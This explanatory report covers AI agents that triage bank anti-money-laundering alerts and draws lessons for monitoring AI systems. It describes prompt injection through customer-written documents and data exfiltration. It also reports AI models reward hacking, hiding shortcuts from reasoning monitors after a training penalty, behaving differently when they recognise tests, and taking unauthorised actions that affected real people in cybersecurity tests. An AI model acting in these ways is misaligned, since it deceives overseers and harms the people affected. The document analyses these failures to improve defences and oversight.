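aₜ = π(g, D, Hₜ₋₁)

Hₜ = C(Hₜ₋₁ ⊕ (aₜ, rₜ))

Here π is the language model, g is its guidance on how to investigate, D describes the searches it can run, and Hₜ₋₁ is the history so far. The action aₜ is either a final answer or one or more searches, and rₜ is what those searches return. The function C turns the old history and the new material into the history for the next round.

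If an agent reviewed the alert on the schoolteacher, it might first retrieve her past payments and find that $60,000 is far larger than usual. It could then look up the sender, find that it is a law firm, and search the web for a notice of her aunt's death. Finally, it would recommend closing or escalating the alert and record its reasons. The investigation ends when the model stops requesting searches and submits a valid answer, so its thoroughness depends on which searches the model chooses to run.

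Analysts search for bad news about a customer, such as a fraud conviction. *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026), from the software vendor Taktile, says that an analyst needs 30 to 90 minutes to check one business customer, and that this search is the bottleneck. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and gives each person a score. They tested whether it could distinguish politically exposed people and people on sanctions lists or watchlists from people with no such record. A bank's task is often harder, for example when an innocent customer has the same name as a criminal.

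Other agents draft the SAR. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) divides this work among several agents, which plan the report, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check the draft. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes a similar system that also links flagged transactions to the relevant rules. A person must still review its drafts before the bank files them.

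Banks can give agents more freedom by letting them close alerts themselves. Bretton AI (2026) sells banks agents that complete first-level reviews and escalate complex cases to human investigators. An investigator then sees the customers the agent found suspicious but may never see those it cleared. If the agent wrongly clears a launderer, nobody may notice.

### How often agents reach the right decision

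The most detailed results come from a benchmark that Bretton AI released in late 2026, which Randall describes in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (2026). The company tested 14 models on 79 first-level investigations. To pass a case, a model had to make the correct escalation decision and produce an accurate record that a bank could defend.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of the best model, Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
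| Pass rate of the fifth-best model, GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |
| Attempts in which the decision matched the human analysts' | 65% |
| Attempts that also had an acceptable record | 28% |
| Average pass rate with ten or more counterparties | 13% |
| Cases that every model failed | 24 of 79 |

In more than half of the attempts that reached the correct decision, the record was inadequate. A bank that checked only the decisions would have missed this. The ranking of the models is less certain because 79 cases are too few to separate models whose pass rates differ by a few points.

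Bretton AI has a commercial interest in these results, because low scores for general-purpose models could persuade banks to buy a specialised product, although in February the company had written that AI workflows "excel at automating high-volume, repetitive L1 alert reviews". But a smaller test by another firm had similar results. Cove Labs, which evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. Even the best model got one in three risk ratings wrong, according to O'Donoghue (2026), in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*.

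An agreement rate of 65% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two analysts would agree with each other and what the mix of cases was. At the illustrative bank, analysts file 960 SARs from 20,680 alerts, so an agent that closed every alert would agree with them 95% of the time while missing all 960 cases they reported. The share of cases deserving escalation that the agent closes is a more useful figure. Randall reports that eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless cases.

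Evidence on time saved comes mainly from banks and vendors. FNBO, an Omaha bank, says its AI agents halve the time needed to research alerts on fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). That figure doesn't show whether the bank's decisions got better or worse.

A bank would need to know both. Suppose agents cut the cost of a review at the illustrative bank from $100 to $50, which saves about $1 million on 20,680 alerts. If the agents close 35% of the 700 alerts on launderers and analysts would have closed 20%, the bank misses 105 more launderers. It saves about $10,000 for each additional launderer missed, which isn't worthwhile if catching one prevents more than $10,000 of harm. An agent that only gathers the records could reduce the number missed by giving analysts more time to think about difficult cases.

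### Why a convincing narrative can mislead a reviewer

The agent that investigates an alert reads the customer's records and describes what looks suspicious or innocent in them. Its narrative can't explain why the alert went off unless the bank gives the agent information about how the detection model reached the score.

Suppose the detection model flagged the teacher because the account that sent her $60,000 had also paid three known money mules that month. The agent investigates the large payment, finds the death notice and a letter from the law firm, and writes a clear narrative about an inheritance. Every sentence in it could be true, but it doesn't address the payments to the mules, and a reviewer who reads only the narrative would have no reason to ask about them.

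OCBC reduces this problem by giving its language model the ten largest SHAP contributions, but SHAP's weaknesses then carry over into the narrative. For example, SHAP gives each fact a separate contribution, so the language model may call two facts individually suspicious when they are suspicious only in combination.

The agent's reasons for its recommendation may also be wrong. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) warn in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* that language models can invent facts, lose track of where information came from, and give explanations that do not reflect the actual decision. They propose a fixed format in which the model must cite its evidence and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. In the teacher's case, the payments to the mules would belong in the separate list, where a reviewer could see them if the agent had found them.

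Torres and colleagues also propose changing a case slightly and running it again. For example, a bank could remove the law firm's letter from the teacher's file. If the agent still recommends closing the alert and its other reasons stay the same, the letter probably mattered less than the original narrative suggested. If it now recommends escalation, the letter mattered. This checks only the agent's reasons, so the bank would have to study the detection model's separately.

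Reviewers may also trust a narrative too much, as the fraud analysts' misplaced confidence in SHAP explanations suggests. The effect could be stronger with a narrative than with a list of features, because a narrative also states a conclusion.

### Text that customers can write

Launderers can influence a boosted-tree model only through its features, such as the amounts and timing of their payments. An agent also reads text, including payment references, invoices and company websites, much of it written by customers or the people they deal with.

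This text could contain instructions meant for the agent. A language model receives both the bank's instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it may follow an instruction it finds in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the formulas above, the planted text is part of a search result rₜ and enters the history Hₜ, so it can affect every later search and the recommendation.

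The text could also be false without containing any hidden instructions. For example, a website that describes a plausible business gives the agent an innocent explanation for a shell company's payments. False documents can fool human analysts too, but a gullible analyst affects only their own cases. A bank may use the same agent on all its alerts, so a weakness in that agent could affect thousands of cases.

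Either method could help a launderer whom the detection model has already flagged. Making that model more robust would not prevent this, because the model correctly raises the alert and the agent then closes it. A manipulated agent would do what a corrupt analyst does, but the launderer would not have to pay a bribe. Nobody knows how often launderers try this, and the pass rates above don't measure how well agents resist it.

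Manipulation could also expose the bank's suspicions. An agent that can read confidential files and contact outside websites might send information from the files to those sites, even though the bank is not allowed to reveal its reports of suspicious activity.

### Defences against false and planted text

Telling an agent to ignore instructions in documents is a weak defence, because it works only if the model follows that instruction. A bank gets stronger protection by using separate components to read documents and make recommendations. The first could read an invoice and return only the supplier, amount and date in a fixed format. The second would receive only those fields and base its recommendation on them. This leaves much less room for a planted instruction to influence the recommendation, but it also removes details that an investigator might find useful.

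Restricting what the agent can do limits the damage if someone manages to manipulate it. If it can't close alerts, it can only mislead the person who does, and if it has no web access, it can't send anything to the web.

Banks can also check the narrative against their own records. An ordinary program can confirm that $60,000 arrived on the stated day from the stated account, and persuasive wording can't change the result. Some evidence suggests that connecting a language model to source documents helps. Nie and colleagues report high faithfulness for their system, which answers questions about customers. In tests of such systems, however, faithfulness usually means that the documents support the answer, so an answer based on a forged invoice can still count as faithful.

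Bretton AI's benchmark suggests that fact-checking would leave most wrong decisions uncorrected. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from errors of judgement rather than errors in the data. Using a second language model to check the first, as *Co-Investigator AI* does, could catch some errors of judgement. But all 14 models failed the same 24 cases, so the second model may often fail on the same cases as the first.

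A bank can reduce the risk from false documents by keeping track of who controls each piece of information.

| Information | Who can write or change it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's payment records | The bank | That a payment took place, and its amount and date |
| A payment reference | The sender | What the sender chose to write |
| An invoice or a company's website | The customer or a counterparty | What that party claims |
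| A company register | A public body, partly from what companies submit | That the company exists, and what it has declared |

The bank could then let text from customers and counterparties raise suspicion but not lower it enough to close an alert. This resembles a monotone constraint on a detection model. The agent could no longer clear the teacher on the strength of her letter alone, so a person would have to call the law firm on a number the bank found independently. That would protect the bank from a forged letter, but analysts would have more work and honest customers would wait longer.

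Most of the evidence for these defences in anti-laundering work is indirect. A bank could test its own agent in a copy of the system by running the same known laundering cases with and without planted text and comparing the share that the agent closes.

### Human sign-off and samples of closed alerts

A person required to approve every closure would find very few mistakes. Suppose an agent at the illustrative bank makes the same mistakes as the analysts, closing 20% of the 700 alerts on launderers and escalating 2% of the 19,980 alerts on innocent customers. It recommends 19,720 closures, of which 140 are alerts on launderers, or one in 141. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each closure needs about 660 hours and can do little more than read the narrative. At 30 minutes each, the reviews take almost 10,000 hours and use up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

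The bank could instead take a random sample of closed alerts and have analysts investigate them properly. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 14 launderers. If the agent missed twice as many launderers, for example because they had learned to manipulate it, the sample would contain about 28, and the difference would probably be too large to be due to chance. Sampling closed alerts is far more efficient than sampling customers who never triggered an alert.

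At $100 per review, the sample would cost $200,000. The analysts should start from the original records and read the agent's narrative only after reaching their own conclusion, or they may repeat its mistakes. They would still miss some launderers, and by the time they found others the money might be gone. A bank could therefore also require human approval for the closures that depend most on documents from the customer.

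### What supervisors have done

American regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on models. The OCC said at the time that a request for information on banks' use of such systems would follow "in the near future", but none appears to have come out by early December.

By the summer, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were nevertheless including AI in routine examinations and asking detailed questions about governance, vendors and kill switches (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*). In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that American regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These regulators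 were mainly worried about cyberattacks and financial stability, so their questions may not cover agents that wrongly close alerts.

In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators also published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Later that month, attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that had left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

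The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence", but the framework covers the generative and agentic systems that banks already use. It creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners may consider what a bank allows an agent to do, which data it can reach, and when a person must review its work. They may also treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit.

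The framework distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. Approving all 19,720 closures would put a human in the loop, while checking a sample could be part of having a human on the loop. The choice may depend on the consequences of a mistake, how easily the bank can reverse it, and the number of cases. These considerations conflict for alerts, because the number of closures favours monitoring, but a launderer's money may be impossible to recover, which favours approval. The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. An agent could agree with analysts on 95% of alerts and still close most of those on launderers, a failure that average performance would not reveal.

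The OCC (2026) wants examiners to focus more on what could go wrong and how much authority the agent has than on how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. This comparison is sensible for payments, but it could lead a bank to underestimate the risk of letting an agent draft alert reviews. If a hurried analyst approves whatever the draft recommends, the agent is in effect making the decision.

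## What this experience suggests for overseeing AI systems

A bank that lets an AI agent review alerts has to monitor the agent as well as its customers. AI developers monitor their models on a much larger scale, searching records of what the models do for misbehaviour such as breaking into computer systems or reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly). The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

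### Rare incidents and incomplete records

Serious misbehaviour by AI agents is even rarer in the records than laundering is among bank customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic.

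The illustrative bank flags about 2% of its customers, similar to the share of transcripts Anthropic flagged, and roughly one in 30 of the bank's alerts is on a launderer. Anthropic found one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Its first scan looked only for internet access, so the other flags weren't false accusations, but they still had to be checked. At the $100 per review assumed for the bank, human review would have cost $920 million. Using Claude makes such a search affordable, though a reviewer from the same family as the models it checks may overlook the same things they do.

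Tests before release can miss rare behaviour. According to *the perilous state of frontier ai* (2026), OpenAI's method of simulating a model's deployment can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour in one message in a million would fall below that limit, but it would still happen 1,000 times in a billion messages.

AI developers have better records than banks, but like banks, they lack a reliable answer to check their monitors against. A transcript can show that an agent entered a system without permission, just as a bank's records show that $60,000 arrived, but it doesn't establish why the agent did so or whether it would do something worse elsewhere. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report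 scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game these tests.

Monitors that learn from past detections can miss the same things earlier monitors missed, as banks' models do. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting AI models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire built probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to pick up this signal. If a developer trained such a probe only on cheating that earlier monitors had caught, good results on similar cases would be little evidence that it could detect other kinds.

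Reviewers can also miss cases that never reach them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The search had left these out, and Anthropic noticed them only while gathering records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A more accurate detector wouldn't have found an incident in transcripts that were never searched. TD Bank's monitoring software had a much larger gap of this kind.

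### How a penalty hid shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can search that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, calls this approach promising because people checking agents by hand are unlikely to keep up as the agents' work becomes more complex. But it works only while the reasoning still mentions the misbehaviour.

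*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this stopped being a safe assumption. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| What Google measured | Change during training |
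|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. These figures are rough because the 26% refers to features that tend to accompany shortcuts, not to confirmed cases. But they show that suspicious wording can fall by 61% without a similar fall in shortcuts.

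Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can teach it to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose honest work earns an average score of 0.6, because it sometimes fails, and a shortcut earns 1, or 0.5 after a penalty if the reasoning mentions it. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it discourages shortcuts that the model mentions but favours unmentioned ones over honest work. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything.

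Google's run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. However, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, so the penalty was probably the cause. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer who counted only suspicious wording would have concluded that the model was improving. A bank makes a similar mistake if it treats a fall in alerts or suspicious activity reports as proof that laundering has fallen. Google could see the problem because it also examined the solutions, but a bank has no comparable second measure for most of its customers.

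Low counts of cheating in newer models need the same scrutiny. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be a real improvement if the test could detect cheating that the models no longer mentioned, but if it depended on what they wrote, some of the cheating might only have become harder to see.

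### What METR concluded from Anthropic's evidence

Monitoring that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem. Let q be the chance, before any monitoring, that a model is prone to serious misbehaviour, and r the chance that monitoring would reveal this if it were true. Leaving aside false alarms, the chance after a clean result is

q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

If an AI system has a 10% chance of having some kind of misbehaviour, and a test would catch it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the test would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. Developers don't know how often their tests would catch kinds of misbehaviour they haven't yet found, just as banks don't know what share of money laundering they detect.

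Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models, meaning a widespread tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend. If it has missed such misalignment, the report calls it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

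In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded. METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

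A bank might have little laundering because the local criminals are incompetent, but that would be no evidence that its software works. Limited capability offers no lasting protection, so Anthropic would need stronger evidence from its monitoring as its models became more capable.

METR had less access than a bank examiner would expect. Its review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR couldn't check the monitoring directly. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. METR says it didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

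Anthropic has since promised evaluators more access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal and objects that METR lacks the necessary independence, staff and authority, since Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can demand records and impose penalties. But even legal authority isn't enough, since launderers used TD Bank for years while it was under supervision.

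### How an AI system differs from a launderer

A launderer is an outsider who gets little feedback about the bank's software. An AI system can get far more feedback about its monitor if its developer uses the monitor's results in training. Training then rewards behaviour that the monitor accepts, including misbehaviour it can't detect.

| | A launderer at a bank | An AI system at its developer |
|---|---|---|
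| Feedback about the monitor | Occasional questions, frozen accounts or leaks | Possibly a score on every training example |
| Reason for evading it | To keep the money and avoid arrest | Possibly none, since training can favour evasion without any plan |
| Available evidence | The bank's own transactions and customer files | Actions, written reasoning and internal activity |
| Repeating the case | The bank can't rerun a customer's history | The developer can run a copy many times |

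Adversarial training carries a risk for AI developers that it doesn't carry for banks. When a bank trains its detection model on altered transactions, the training changes only that model. An AI developer can also train the system it monitors, and might teach that system to avoid the monitor.

Research on strategic classification suggests that a bank can discourage evasion by making it cost launderers more than they gain. This approach works less well for overseeing AI systems. A launderer who leaves money in an account for longer has to wait to use it, but a model may lose nothing when it stops mentioning a shortcut.

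Developers can rerun a situation to measure how often a model misbehaves, but a bank investigating one launderer has only one history and can't estimate such a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%.

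A developer can also change one detail and rerun the copy, for example to see whether a warning about real people would have stopped the behaviour. Banks can test their own detection models this way, but not their customers.

Rerunning a test is inconclusive if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Newer models behaved better in the British institute's testing, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or the models knew they were being tested. A bank whose alerts decline is similarly unsure whether launderers have stopped or adapted. The AI developer can at least examine the model's internal workings.

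### Monitors that read internal activity

Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from seeking a complete account of models' internal workings towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

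One of the new tools translates a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models for this. The first, V, receives a list of numbers h from inside the model under study and writes a description. The second, R, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training adjusts both so that

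R(V(h)) ≈ h

The tool uses the same idea as the autoencoders that banks use to find unusual customers, except that the compressed version is text a person can read. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases that a search of the model's written reasoning could not have found, in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

The method doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are faithful. Training rewards V for text that helps R recover the numbers, and a description could help R while being wrong about something that matters to a reviewer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt. For instance, if the tool reports that a model suspects it is being tested, researchers can remove the clues that suggest a test and see whether the description and the behaviour change.

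A plausible description of a model's internal activity can mislead a reviewer, just as a SHAP explanation can. Developers should therefore test these descriptions against changes in behaviour before relying on them to clear a model. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that describe internal activity, but according to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

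### Auditing what the monitor cleared

Banks' experience gives AI developers a good reason to investigate cases that their monitors didn't flag. Developers can do this much more cheaply than banks, because they already hold the transcripts and can use AI for the first review. If misbehaviour occurs in one unflagged transcript in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case. Reviewers would still have to recognise it, so they should examine what the agent did before reading its own account of its actions.

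They also need to check that the sample comes from a complete list. Anthropic's fourth incident was not in its original set of 141,000 transcripts, so no sample of that set could have included it. An outside evaluator could compare the list with independent records, such as computing bills or network logs, to find activity that the monitoring missed.

Developers can estimate recall by planting known problems, as banks can with artificial laundering. For example, they can train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether investigators can find the fault without being told what it is. In one such test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with their tool did better than agents without it. But a deliberately created fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, just as isolated schemes planted in a bank's data may be easier to find than real laundering.

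### Keeping some checks out of training

Google's finding is a strong reason to keep some monitors out of training, including those that read a model's internal activity. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe detected reward hacking, the model might stop cheating, or it might cheat in a way that the probe didn't detect. A second probe that wasn't used in training could help show which had happened, as long as it didn't rely on the same signal.

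A check can influence training even if the model is never penalized for failing it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest detected problems. That version may be the safest, or it may be the one whose problems the check is worst at finding. The developer should assess the chosen version with a different check, and replace that check if its results start to guide later training.

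A developer who keeps a check out of training gives up a direct way to correct the faults it finds. A reasonable compromise is to use some checks for training and reserve others for measurement. When a reserved check finds a problem, the developer can look for the cause, such as a task that rewards shortcuts, and fix that instead of penalising whatever triggered the check.
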